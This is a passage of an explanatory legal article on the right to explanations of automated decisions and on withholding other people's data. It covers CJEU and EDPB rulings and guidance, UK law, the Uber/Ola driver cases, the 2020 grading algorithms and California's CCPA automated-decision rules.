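The CJEU first dealt with what an explanation must contain. The GDPR's word for "meaningful" emphasizes usefulness in the Dutch and Portuguese versions and importance in the Spanish and Polish ones. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also drew on the Czech and Polish versions of "logic involved", which translate as "procedure" and "principles". They concluded that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

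In paragraph 57, the CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation", which ended the scholarly dispute. Under paragraph 59, a company does not satisfy that right by merely sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Under paragraph 61, a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court did not hold that CK may never see the formula.

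Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) went further on that point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Advocates General are members of the CJEU who propose a solution before the judges decide, and the judges are free to depart from it. Richard de la Tour considered that companies do not have to disclose algorithms, since people without technical training cannot understand them. A company may disclose them voluntarily if it adds an explanation that CK can follow. In his view, the company must describe its method, the criteria it took into account and their weighting.

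In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler answer sufficient, in which the agency tells CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had recommended this kind of counterfactual explanation. The CJEU presented it as one possibility for this kind of profiling and did not make it a general rule.

The judges also addressed the contradiction between CK's very good score and the operator's decision to refuse her. If the agency had withheld the profile that the operator actually used, CK could obtain it through the ordinary right to see her own data. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her, because the difference is part of the logic of the decision.

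### Whether CK must be able to check the explanation

Richard de la Tour would have answered yes to question 3(a). In his view, the information must be complete enough for CK to verify that it is accurate and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

The judgment does not require that CK be able to detect an invented explanation herself. The CJEU merged question 3(a) with the first two questions and treated all of them as asking how full an explanation she can demand. The agency must explain what it "actually applied", so an invented explanation breaks the law, but the only checking the judges discussed was of her own data, such as spotting a wrong date of birth, which she can do by looking at that data.

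The Vienna court asked question 3(b) only in case the answer to 3(a) was yes. The CJEU answered 3(b) anyway, together with 3(c) and the questions on trade secrets and on Article 15(4), without settling whether CK has a right to verify anything.

### Who decides what she may see

In paragraphs 67 to 76 of its judgment, the CJEU treated other people's data and trade secrets alike. It started from Recitals 4 and 63, which call for weighing both sides' rights rather than refusing all information. In an earlier case about copies of personal data, it had held that companies should, where possible, give access in a way that does not infringe other people's rights.

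The procedure comes from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment on evidence in court. A national court may require the parties to show it other people's data so it can weigh the interests. It may then pass on all or part of the data to the other side, to the extent that side needs it for an effective remedy under Article 47. In paragraph 74 the CJEU applied this to explanations and gave supervisory authorities the same role as courts. If a company thinks the information due to someone contains protected data about others, it "must" disclose that information to the authority or court, which weighs the rights and decides how much access to give.

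For question 3(b), this means that the data goes to the authority or court before CK sees any of it, and may go no further. But the Vienna court had wanted a body that would check the agency's explanation on CK's behalf, whereas the CJEU described one that decides how much CK may see. A court could deny her the whole list without ever testing the formula against it. The judgment doesn't prevent the court from also testing the formula, and Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities obtain all the personal data they need for their tasks.

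The CJEU did not separately answer question 3(c). It neither required the agency to pseudonymise the data for CK nor ruled this out, and a court that may release part of the data can presumably release it without names. The CJEU also gave no direct answer on Article 15(4), but the practical result is fairly clear. Other people's rights can limit an explanation after a case-by-case weighing, but they cannot justify withholding it entirely.

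In paragraph 75 of its judgment, the CJEU applied the same reasoning to paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, which as a rule excluded access where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law bars such a provision, because a member state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance. The same objection would apply to a national law that always put other customers' privacy before an applicant's explanation.

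Richard de la Tour proposed the same procedure but expected it to be needed less often. He thought EU lawmakers had already settled most of the balance, because the right to an explanation does not in principle extend to other people's data. Anonymised examples of similar cases could help CK understand her own. An authority or court would have to step in only in cases where the company's information was too limited for her to verify and disclosing the missing part would harm others.

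The CJEU did not repeat that principle. If it had, a bank asked for its past customers' records could have replied that the right does not cover them. Under the judgment, a bank can still say that the records are not part of the "information to be provided", and then it has nothing to refer to anyone. The bank makes that first decision itself, and an authority will review it only if somebody complains.

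### Whether every refusal has to go to an authority

On a literal reading, the ruling requires a company to contact an authority or court each time it leaves other people's data out of an explanation it must give. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, this will add to the burden on supervisory authorities. The added work would be heavy if every lender had to send in its customers' records whenever someone asked why they were refused credit.

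On a narrower and more plausible reading, a company may leave protected material out of its answer to a request, but must produce it once the applicant complains or sues. The duty covers only information that the company would otherwise have to give the applicant, and a counterfactual explanation seldom contains anyone else's record. The procedure also comes from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, where a court was already hearing the dispute.

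Austrian practice so far fits the narrower reading. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for financial service providers in a letter that it would apply the ruling in its proceedings at once. A company that relies on business secrets must make them available to the authority where appropriate, so that the authority can weigh the competing interests. Companies that don't cooperate risk a fine. The letter quotes the CJEU on other people's data, but the authority's own instruction mentions only business secrets.

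The Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly on 28 May 2025, in a different person's complaint against a credit agency. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a trade press report, the court repeatedly asked the agency for the material it called secret and never received it. The court therefore rejected the secrecy claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring. PPC Land does not name the agency, but it is probably the one in CK's case, since both are reported to have merged on 29 September 2021. The complainant learned only during the proceedings that the agency had sent two scores about them to other companies, both meaning very good credit. A court could also reject a company's claim that it is protecting other customers' privacy if the company doesn't show the court whose data it means.

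In both cases the person had to start the procedure by complaining. The CJEU required the company to hand over the data but did not say that the company must open a case. Article 12(4) of the GDPR helps a little, since a company that does not act on a request must give its reasons within a month and mention the right to complain. The weighing can take far longer. PPC Land reports that the person in the May 2025 case complained in December 2018 and that the authority missed its six-month deadline.

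The CJEU also left open what CK would see. Its reference to Article 47 suggests that she must see at least what she needs to challenge the decision effectively. The CJEU did not say whether she may comment on data that only the court has read, or whether the people the data describes may object before the court passes any of it to her.

### Whether the expert's list was needed

If the agency tells CK that she would have passed with an address in another district, she can understand her refusal without the formula or anyone else's score. Under paragraph 62, much of the expert's technical detail is therefore unnecessary as an explanation. The list of other customers was meant to check whether the agency was telling the truth. A counterfactual can also be false, and CK had good reason to doubt the agency because what it had told her did not fit what had happened to her.

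The expert could have begun the check by running the agency's system, which would not have exposed anyone else's data. Instead, the expert planned to do so only as a last resort, after the documented cases had raised doubts.

If the agency no longer has the version it used to score CK, though, the court needs some of the other customers' cases. They are good evidence of the old rule because the agency had already sent the scores to other companies and cannot alter their copies. Anonymised examples of the kind Richard de la Tour had in mind would not work, since nobody could match them to a score the agency had issued. But only the court or its expert has to see the real cases. Under the CJEU's procedure, they could examine the 25 cases and tell CK whether the formula had reproduced their scores.

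### Later decisions

The CJEU only interprets EU law. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court decides the dispute, and the interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue. No later decision by the Vienna court in CK's case appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the agency ever had to produce the list. Austrian decisions since then have mostly been about business secrets, what counts as an explanation and who can claim one. None is reported to have weighed other customers' data against an applicant's explanation.

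The Datenschutzbehörde wrote in its letter that a general description of the scoring method will probably not be enough, and that the answer must deal with the individual's own case. General descriptions are still used as notices. *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung bei T-Mobile Austria GmbH* (2026), a statement by the Austrian phone operator Magenta, describes how its credit check works and which data it uses. In it, Magenta accepts that the check is an automated decision under Article 22. A customer it turns down could still ask for an explanation of her own case.

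In September 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) reported winning a decision from the same authority. An energy supplier had refused a customer after a fully automated rating by the credit agency KSV1870. The authority found the rating unlawful, prohibited KSV1870 from rating the customer this way again without consent, and ordered both companies to give a comprehensible explanation.

Courts have also had to decide when a credit score counts as an automated decision. In Germany, the Regional Court of Bayreuth made this easier to show by presuming that a company that pays for an agency's scores relies heavily on them, unless the other side disproves it (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025).

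Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has been stricter about a different condition, the need for an actual automated decision. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation in 2021. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score, and such a lookup could lead it to refuse a customer payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court had considered that possibility enough. In line with its rulings since December 2025, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof required an automated decision that had actually had legal effects for him or affected him in a similarly significant way. It annulled the judgment because the lower court had never established whether the mail-order company had refused him anything. In Austria, this requirement largely rules out the argument that the words "at least in those cases" in Article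 15(1)(h) extend the right to other situations.

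## What can be handed over when the same data concerns two people?

The records of the customers on the Vienna expert's list contained nothing about CK. Other records, such as a passenger's rating of a driver or a teacher's ranking of a class, are about both the person asking and someone else. A controller cannot leave out such a record just because it is someone else's data, since it is also the data of the person who asked.

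### An exam script with two authors

The leading case concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an open-book finance paper for the fourth time in autumn 2009. In May 2010 he asked the accountants' institute that set the exam for all the data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, arguing that a script is not personal data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed.

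In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The answers show what he knows and how he thinks, and the result can decide whether he enters a profession. The comments assess his work and can affect him. They are also data about the examiner, but that does not take away the candidate's right of access, since the same information can be personal data of several people at once. By the same reasoning, a passenger's rating is data about the driver even though it is the passenger's opinion.

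Nowak could not have his wrong answers corrected, because they accurately showed what he knew on the day. He could have demanded a correction if the institute had mixed up the scripts and marked him on another candidate's answers. The exam questions were not data about him, so his rights did not cover them. The CJEU did not decide whether a candidate may learn who marked his paper, but it noted that the GDPR, which was about to replace the directive, protects the rights of others when a controller provides a copy.

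### How much of the surrounding record to supply

A database entry can be meaningless without the entries around it, which may be about other people. In December 2018 a man known as F.F. asked CRIF, an agency that reports on creditworthiness, for copies of the emails and database extracts that contained his data. CRIF sent him a summary list, and Austria's data protection authority considered that enough.

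In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), usually called the CRIF case, the CJEU held that a copy must reproduce all of a person's data faithfully and intelligibly, so a general description is not enough. The right covers the data and not the documents as such, but the controller must supply extracts or even whole documents if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively. The court thought this particularly likely where the controller has generated the data from other data, as with a credit score, or where an empty field is itself information about the person.

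If that context would harm someone else, the controller has to balance both people's rights and, wherever possible, communicate the data in a way that does not harm the other person. Suppose a woman's credit file contains the entry "default, 2019", which comes from an account she held with her former husband. She needs to know which account and payment the entry refers to. The bank can give her the lines about the missed payment without copying the pages that list his salary and purchases.

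The CRIF ruling concerns documents and extracts that contain the requester's own data among other things, so it does not help someone who wants to see the training data. The records of the five borrowers nearest to Anna, the refused loan applicant, contain nothing about her, so she could not demand them as context for the copy of her own data.

### The names of staff who opened a file

Seven weeks after the CRIF ruling, the CJEU applied the same balancing to employees. J.M. worked for the Finnish bank Pankki S and was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had opened his customer file several times at the end of 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked at it, when and why. The bank explained that its auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, because a debtor of one of J.M.'s clients had the same surname as he did. It refused to name the employees.

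In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU held that J.M. was entitled to the dates and purposes. He was entitled to the employees' names only if he could not effectively exercise his rights without them, and even then the bank would have to take the employees' rights into account. Whether he needed the names depended on what he was disputing. They might have helped him prove that the employees had acted without the bank's instructions, but he did not claim that. He doubted the reason the bank had given, and he could complain about that to the supervisory authority, which can demand whatever information it needs from the bank.

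A controller can apply this reasoning to other records about two people. It has to ask what the person wants to do with the withheld information and whether something less revealing would be enough. J.M. could use the dates and the number of times his file had been opened to test whether the bank's explanation was plausible. But the ruling left him with a weaker check than he wanted, because he had to rely on the authority to investigate.

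### The European guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, sets out a method for applying Article 15(4) in its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023). The controller first establishes that a full answer would actually harm another person's rights in the case at hand. A general worry about other people's privacy is not enough. The controller then weighs the interests, especially how likely and severe the harm would be, and looks for a way to reconcile them, such as blacking out part of the text. It decides whose right prevails only if it finds no such way.

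Two of the EDPB's examples have different outcomes. In one, a customer asks a retailer for the recording of his telephone sales call. The sales agent's voice is on it, but the agent is hard to identify and spoke only about work, so the retailer may release the whole recording. In the other, an adult who spent years in care as a child asks the youth welfare office for the file, which may contain sensitive information about parents, social workers and other children. The office cannot reject the request for that reason. It has to go through the file in detail and may black out names.

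The EDPB also says that a controller's economic interests do not count as "rights and freedoms of others" unless they involve a protected right such as a trade secret, and that effort alone is no ground for refusing a request. A controller can take up to two extra months to answer a complex request, and the need to remove other people's data can help make a request complex. If it withholds anything, it must give reasons specific to the case.

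The CJEU has departed from the EDPB's guidelines on whether other people's rights can limit access to the information listed in Article 15(1)(a) to (h), which includes the explanation of an automated decision. The EDPB considers that Article 15(4) does not apply to this information. In *Pankki S*, however, the CJEU relied on Recital 63 to weigh the employees' rights when applying Article 15(1), and in CK's case it did the same for explanations.

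### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 has its own rule for data about two people, headed *Restriction for the protection of rights of others* (2018). A controller does not have to disclose information that would identify another person unless that person has consented or it is reasonable to disclose it without consent. To decide what is reasonable, the controller must consider the type of information, any duty of confidentiality, any attempt to get consent, whether the other person can consent and whether they have refused.

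In the UK, a controller may withhold data that identifies another person unless that person has consented or it is reasonable to disclose the data without consent, whereas in the EU it must provide the data unless it can demonstrate harm to somebody. The results will often be the same, since a British retailer would probably find it reasonable to release the agent's voice. They are more likely to differ where the other person confided in the controller. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises in *Exemptions* (2025) that withholding is usually reasonable where a duty of confidence exists and the other person has not consented. The ICO lists banks and their customers among the relationships that generally involve such a duty.

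A person counts as identifiable under the British Act if the requester could identify them with other information that the controller reasonably believes the requester has or is likely to get. The ICO gives the example of a man who asks his council for the file on his noise complaint. Blacking out the neighbour's name would not hide the neighbour's identity, because the man knows who lives next door.

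The Act also automatically treats disclosure as reasonable where the other person is a health, social or education worker and the data arises from their work, subject to conditions for each profession. A social worker who wrote a report on a family therefore cannot usually expect the council to withhold her name from the family.

Because the British exemption covers all of Article 15(1) to (3), it also applies to explanations of automated decisions. A British lender can leave out whatever would identify another customer and defend that choice if the applicant complains. The CJEU's ruling that companies must hand disputed data to an authority or court does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit.

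### Six ways to answer one request

Suppose a ride-hailing company suspends a driver, Daniel, because of low ratings, and he asks for the data behind them. One entry reads: "12 May, 23:40, Station Road to 8 Mill Lane, one star, 'on his phone the whole way', passenger Marta K." The company could respond in several ways.

| What the company does | What Daniel gets | What he can learn about Marta |
|---|---|---|
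| Blacks out her name | date, route, rating and comment | probably who she is, since he drove her home |
| Blacks out her name, the date and the route | rating and comment | little, unless he remembers the phone call |
| Combines ratings | "three one-star ratings in May" | almost nothing |
| Asks for her consent | the full entry, if she agrees | whatever she allows |
| Takes extra time | the same entry, up to two months later | nothing less than before |
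| Refuses part of the request | the rating, with reasons for withholding the rest | little |

Removing only the name is the most obvious step and the least useful one here. Removing the date and route as well protects Marta much better, but it harms Daniel more than it seems to. If he was in hospital on 12 May and somebody else was driving on his account, the date is the only fact that would clear him.

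He can see from a monthly total how he lost his account, but he can't find anything in it to dispute. A total is also legally weak in the EU, because under the CRIF ruling a general description of data is not a copy. The company can give him the total instead of details that would harm Marta, but not just because totals are easier to produce.

Marta's consent would avoid the conflict. British rules do not require the company to ask for it, and the ICO warns that asking can reveal the requester's data. Marta would learn that Daniel has demanded his file and might guess why. The ICO also doubts that employees can freely consent when their employer asks them, so consent is a poor solution for testimony from colleagues. If Marta refuses, a British controller must still consider whether disclosure is reasonable without her consent.

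Extra time protects people only if the company uses it to redact the data properly, or to release several ratings together so that Daniel cannot match each one to the trip he has just finished.

On these facts, the company should probably give Daniel the rating and the comment, and withhold the route and Marta's name. Whether he gets the date depends on what he disputes. If he says he was not driving that night, he needs it, and the company could confirm the date without giving the time or the address. If Marta had reported an assault, she might suffer much more serious harm and the company might have to withhold more, although Daniel would also have more to lose from an accusation he could not answer. The company should also warn him about using what he receives. According to the EDPB, a person who publishes a recorded call with someone else becomes a controller for that person's data, and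 the same would apply if he posted Marta's comment online.

### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers have taken requests like Daniel's to court. Uber and its competitor Ola ran their European businesses through Dutch companies, so drivers, many of them from the UK, sued in Amsterdam. The district court decided three cases in March 2021, one about Ola and two about Uber, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three on 4 April 2023.

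The drivers wanted their data partly to use in other disputes. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, they argued that the extent of algorithmic control over their work was important evidence that they were employees. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), Ola had already sent its drivers digital files and copies of documents, and its privacy statement gave general information about how it used data. The drivers asked for more, including the recipients of their data and information on automated decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), a summary of the Ola appeal by a foundation that tracks labour law, lists the "fraud probability score" that Ola gave each driver, an "earning profile" and the way it allocated rides.

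The district court gave drivers access to passengers' ratings in anonymised form. Individual ratings are more useful to a driver than an average, since he can see whether one angry passenger or a steady run of poor marks lowered his score. But if the ratings come with dates or in their original order, a driver may be able to match them to his trip log. Removing the dates and the order prevents this but also prevents him from showing that a particular rating was unfair, a limit the court accepted to protect passengers.

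The dispute over profiles and automated decisions depended more on whether Article 22 applied than on other people's privacy. In 2021 the district court found that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough for the article to apply. It also accepted that Uber's staff had been involved in deactivating the accounts of drivers the company accused of fraud. Article 22 covered only Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay, and Ola had to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision.

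The Court of Appeal went much further in the drivers' favour. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR), describes a right to meaningful information about the logic behind matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing. According to WageIndicator, the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The judges also rejected Uber's defence that humans had decided on the deactivations, because they considered the employees' role little more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023, after Uber complied too slowly, a court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

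Uber could explain the logic of its matching without exposing other drivers, by telling a driver that distance, waiting time or past behaviour counts, and roughly how much. Explaining why a particular ride went to someone else is harder, because the reason may be that another driver was 200 metres nearer. Uber could still say that a closer driver was available without identifying that person. This is enough to understand the decision, but not to check it.

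The EDPB gives the example of a player whom a gaming platform bans for cheating. The platform must give him the information that led to the ban, such as the date and time of the cheating, so that he can check whether it is right, but it may keep secret how its detection software works. A driver whose account is deactivated for alleged fraud likewise needs to see the trips in question. If passengers took part in those trips or reported him, the company faces the same choices as it did with Marta's entry.

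### Grades that depended on other pupils

Ratings and ranks can both concern more than one person, because a rating is one person's opinion of another and a rank depends on the people above and below. In 2020, rankings helped decide the grades of hundreds of thousands of pupils in England. The EDPB treats an employee's ranking in a promotion round as her personal data, so she can ask for it, but the employer may have to withhold a colleague's comments about her if they would identify the colleague.

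The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils by ability. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model that relied mainly on this ranking and on the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for the pupils' earlier exam results.

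Suppose a school has ten pupils in a subject, and the model gives the class two As, three Bs and five Cs. The pupil her teacher ranked sixth gets a C, even if the teacher predicted a B. She would have got the B if the teacher had ranked her one place higher, or if earlier pupils at the school had done a little better. The model gave nearly 40% of A-level entries in England a lower grade than the teacher had proposed.

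After the results came out, such a pupil could ask for her predicted grade, her rank and the grade the model had calculated. All three are data about her on the reasoning in *Nowak*. British law departs from *Nowak* by exempting exam scripts from access requests, but there were no scripts in 2020. Schools and exam boards can also hold back marks, but only until 40 days after the results or five months after the request, whichever is sooner.

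Telling a student that she ranked "sixth out of ten" reveals that five classmates ranked higher, even though it names none of them, and friends who compare their ranks can reconstruct much of the list. The school could not give her the full list without the classmates' consent or a good reason. The teacher who made the ranking has less protection, because the Act's presumption in favour of disclosing data about education workers usually prevents a school from withholding a ranking to protect its author.

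A table of the school's past grades would normally have been enough to explain how earlier pupils influenced a grade. The table stops being anonymous when only two or three pupils took the subject in a year, since everyone at the school may know who they were. Ofqual's model gave teachers' predictions more weight for small groups because so few results were a poor statistical guide. As a result, the grades that were hardest to explain without identifying earlier pupils also depended least on those pupils' results.

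The day after the A-level results, the ICO said that the law strictly limits solely automated decisions with significant effects, but noted Ofqual's position that there had been none, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. It told pupils to complain to their exam board before coming to the regulator. Ofqual's position was open to doubt, because under the European guidelines human involvement counts only if the person can change the result, and the teachers supplied the inputs but had no say over what the model did with them. The question no longer needed settling after 17 August, when Ofqual abandoned the model's grades and let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. No ICO enforcement decision on the matter appears to be public.

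The Swiss-based International Baccalaureate (IB) organisation, which offers a school-leaving qualification in about 150 countries, also cancelled its exams that spring. It calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's earlier results. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the organisation refused requests to publish its model and insisted that the model was not an algorithm. So many graduates and parents in Norway complained that the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) wrote to ask the organisation how that year's grading differed from the usual method.

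Norway's data protection authority asked the organisation for details and for confirmation that it complied with seven aspects of the GDPR. On 8 August 2020 the authority then issued a draft decision ordering the organisation to redo the grades, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The authority objected to grades based on "school context" and "historical data", according to a law firm's commentary, Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020).

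*Nowak* supports this approach, because the CJEU held there that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose for which the controller collected it. The purpose of exam data is to measure the candidate's own knowledge. A grade that falls because earlier pupils at the school did badly may therefore be inaccurate data about the pupil, even if the organisation calculated it as intended. To argue this, the pupil needs to know only that the model used other pupils' results, and does not have to see them.

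The organisation could reasonably answer that without exams every grade was an estimate, and that ignoring schools' past results would have benefited pupils with generous teachers at the expense of pupils with strict ones. The Norwegian authority's argument was therefore strongest for pupils whose coursework was much better than their school's record suggested.

The organisation had until 21 August to respond. It adjusted its results instead of abandoning the model, and promised that no student would receive a lower grade than before. Mishcon de Reya then asked whether the ICO would have to investigate. Neither regulator appears to have published a final decision, so the argument that a grade can be inaccurate because it depends on other pupils remains untested.

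## What must businesses explain in California, and what protects other consumers?

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) would not have covered the Norwegian complaint about the International Baccalaureate, because the organisation is a non-profit foundation and the Act generally binds only for-profit companies. It also exempts companies with annual revenue below about $26.6 million, unless they trade in personal data on a large scale. The Act protects "consumers", a term that covers every California resident. Employees and job applicants have been fully included since an exemption expired in January 2023.

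The state legislature passed the Act in 2018, and voters extended it in November 2020 through a ballot measure, Proposition 24. The measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes the detailed rules and shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General. It also required the agency to make businesses give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, a phrase that also appears in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

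### Why a refused borrower has to use other laws

The agency's rules list lending among the decisions that a business must explain, but Anna, whom a lender turned down at an income of €31,000, could hardly have used them if she had applied in California. Section 1798.145 of the state's Civil Code, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, exempts data that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, such as credit reports and a lender's use of them. It also exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial companies. That information includes most of what a person writes on a loan application. Both exemptions were still in the 2025 text quoted in Zwicky's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026).

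The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, which concern her own file. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, federal law also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. California's rules on lending decisions matter mainly for people the federal privacy law doesn't cover, possibly including a self-employed person who wants a loan for her business.

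Suppose Anna instead applies for a job at a large California delivery company that gives every applicant an online test. The eight records from her loan example now describe past employees, with test scores in place of incomes and "met their targets" in place of "repaid". Anna scores 31. Only two of the five past employees with the nearest scores met their targets, so the company's program gives her 40 out of 100. The program rejects everyone below 60, and nobody reads her application.

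### What she can already ask for

Anna can make a "request to know", the Californian counterpart of an access request. She can ask for the specific pieces of personal information the company has collected about her, and for the sources and purposes. The company must cover the past twelve months. If she asks, it must also go back as far as January 2022, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It has 45 days to answer and can extend that to 90.

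Anna's score of 40 is a prediction of how well she will work, not information she gave the company. State assembly member Kevin Kiley asked the Attorney General whether the right to know covers a business's own conclusions about a person. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, issued in March 2022, Attorney General Rob Bonta and his deputy Susan Duncan Lee answered that it does, whether the business drew those inferences from internal or external information. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *CCPA's "right to know" includes inferences drawn from personal information*, the business must have derived the inference from personal information and used it to create a profile of the person. Anna's score meets both conditions.

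The California Attorney General's opinion on inferences does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets, but a business that withholds an inference as a trade secret must prove that it is one, according to IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences* (2022), a report by an association of privacy professionals. Courts give weight to the Attorney General's opinions but are not bound by them.

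Anna can therefore obtain the number 40, but the right to know does not oblige the company to explain it.

### Which automated decisions count

The duty to explain comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The agency's board adopted them unanimously on 24 July 2025, after paring down earlier drafts in response to industry objections, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025). The agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT part. The agency's list of its rules, *Laws & Regulations*, showed no proposed amendments in September 2026. The agency had asked for views on employee data, due by 20 May, but had not drafted anything.

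ADMT is technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. It substantially replaces a human when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement requires someone who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the European guidelines on token human review, but California's version is in binding rules.

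The program must also make a "significant decision", one that provides or denies lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. In employment, this covers hiring, promotion, pay, work allocation, suspension and dismissal. The term excludes advertising and refusing someone a flat solely because it is already taken.

The agency's earlier draft had also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. Under the final version, the decision falls outside the rules if a recruiter weighs Anna's score against her CV and can overrule it, even if the score strongly influences the outcome. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an EU credit agency owes an explanation when a lender draws strongly on its score, so the EU test can cover more decisions. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, objected that the narrower definition left many Californians unprotected. A letter among the public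 comments published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) argued that the proposed rules departed from what the Act authorised.

### What the answer must contain

Before the test, the company must show Anna a notice that it uses ADMT. The notice must explain in plain language how the program works and that she has a right to ask about it. An earlier draft of the rules would also have required companies to remind people of that right immediately after an unfavourable decision. Consumer Reports asked the agency to restore the reminder, but the final rules do not include it, so Anna has to remember her right from the notice.

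If she asks, the company must explain in plain language:

- the specific purpose for which it used the program on her;
- the logic, in enough detail for her to understand how the program processed her information to produce its output about her;
- the outcome, including how the company used that output, whether other factors played a part and what any human did.

It must also tell her how to exercise her other rights, and that it may not retaliate against her for doing so.

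It might be enough for the company to tell her that it used the program to choose whom to interview, and that the program compared her test score of 31 with the scores of past employees. The company would also explain that two in five people with similar scores had met their targets, so the program gave her 40, and that it rejects everyone below 60 and nobody reviewed her result. If the company planned to use the 40 in another significant decision about her, such as her application for a different post, it would have to explain that too.

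This answer does not include anyone's record. The regulations allow the explanation of the logic to include "the parameters that generated the output", and for a program like this one, the five past employees are close to being those parameters. But the wording is "may include", so the company can leave them out. It also does not have to tell Anna that a score just above 32 would have been enough, although that would be more useful to her than anything else in the answer.

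A business that has used ADMT on someone more than four times within twelve months may explain the logic in general terms. For a warehouse worker whose shifts a program assigns every week, it can summarise the year's results, name the factors that influenced them on average and describe how those factors applied to her. The averages cover only her own assignments, not other workers'. Averaging makes it harder to trace one assignment to a colleague who got the better shift, but also harder for her to challenge that assignment. The business must still explain how it used the results, because only the logic can be explained in general terms.

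The business may leave out trade secrets, as well as information that would endanger someone's physical safety or weaken its defences against security breaches or fraud. Consumer Reports wanted the agency to remove the trade secret exclusion. The CJEU requires even trade secrets to be weighed case by case, but California's rules do not.

### The clause on other people

Section 1798.145(k) of the Act protects other people's data by providing that consumers' rights and businesses' obligations "shall not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of other natural persons". The list of what a business may withhold from an ADMT answer does not mention such data. The clause is worded almost like Article 15(4) of the GDPR, which covers only the right to a copy, but it applies to every right in the Act and should therefore cover explanations as well.

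The Act does not define an adverse effect or, unlike the British statute, list factors for judging one. No court can have applied the clause to an ADMT answer yet, because no business owes one before January 2027. The regulations limit the clause's use by requiring a business that refuses part of a request because of an exception in the Act to explain why and send the rest. If Anna asked how the program reached 40 and the company's file on her listed the five employees, the company could remove them but not reject her request outright.

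Under the clause, a request for specific pieces of information also excludes data about the requester that "belongs to, or the business maintains on behalf of, another natural person". If a friend of Anna's keeps a diary in an online storage service, Anna cannot demand the pages about her from the service. Records such as Marta's one-star rating of Daniel, the suspended driver, are harder to classify. Marta wrote the comment, but the ride-hailing company keeps it for its own purposes rather than on her behalf. If the comment does not belong to her, the company has to apply the clause's general rule and decide for itself whether disclosure would harm her.

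The company does not have to ask Marta. Under the same clause, a business may rely on the requester's claims about rights to the data, and it has no duty to look for others who might object or to act in a dispute over those rights. This saves the company work, but Marta may never learn that anyone requested her comment.

The duties to disclose, correct and delete information do not apply to household data, so one flatmate cannot use the right to know to obtain the electricity record of a shared flat. This exemption covers only certain sections of the Act, which do not include the one that authorises the ADMT rules. Suppose a property company's program refuses a tenant a new flat because of late payments on that shared account. The company would still owe her an explanation that mentions the payments, though the clause on other people might stop it from identifying which flatmate paid late.

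### Checking who is asking

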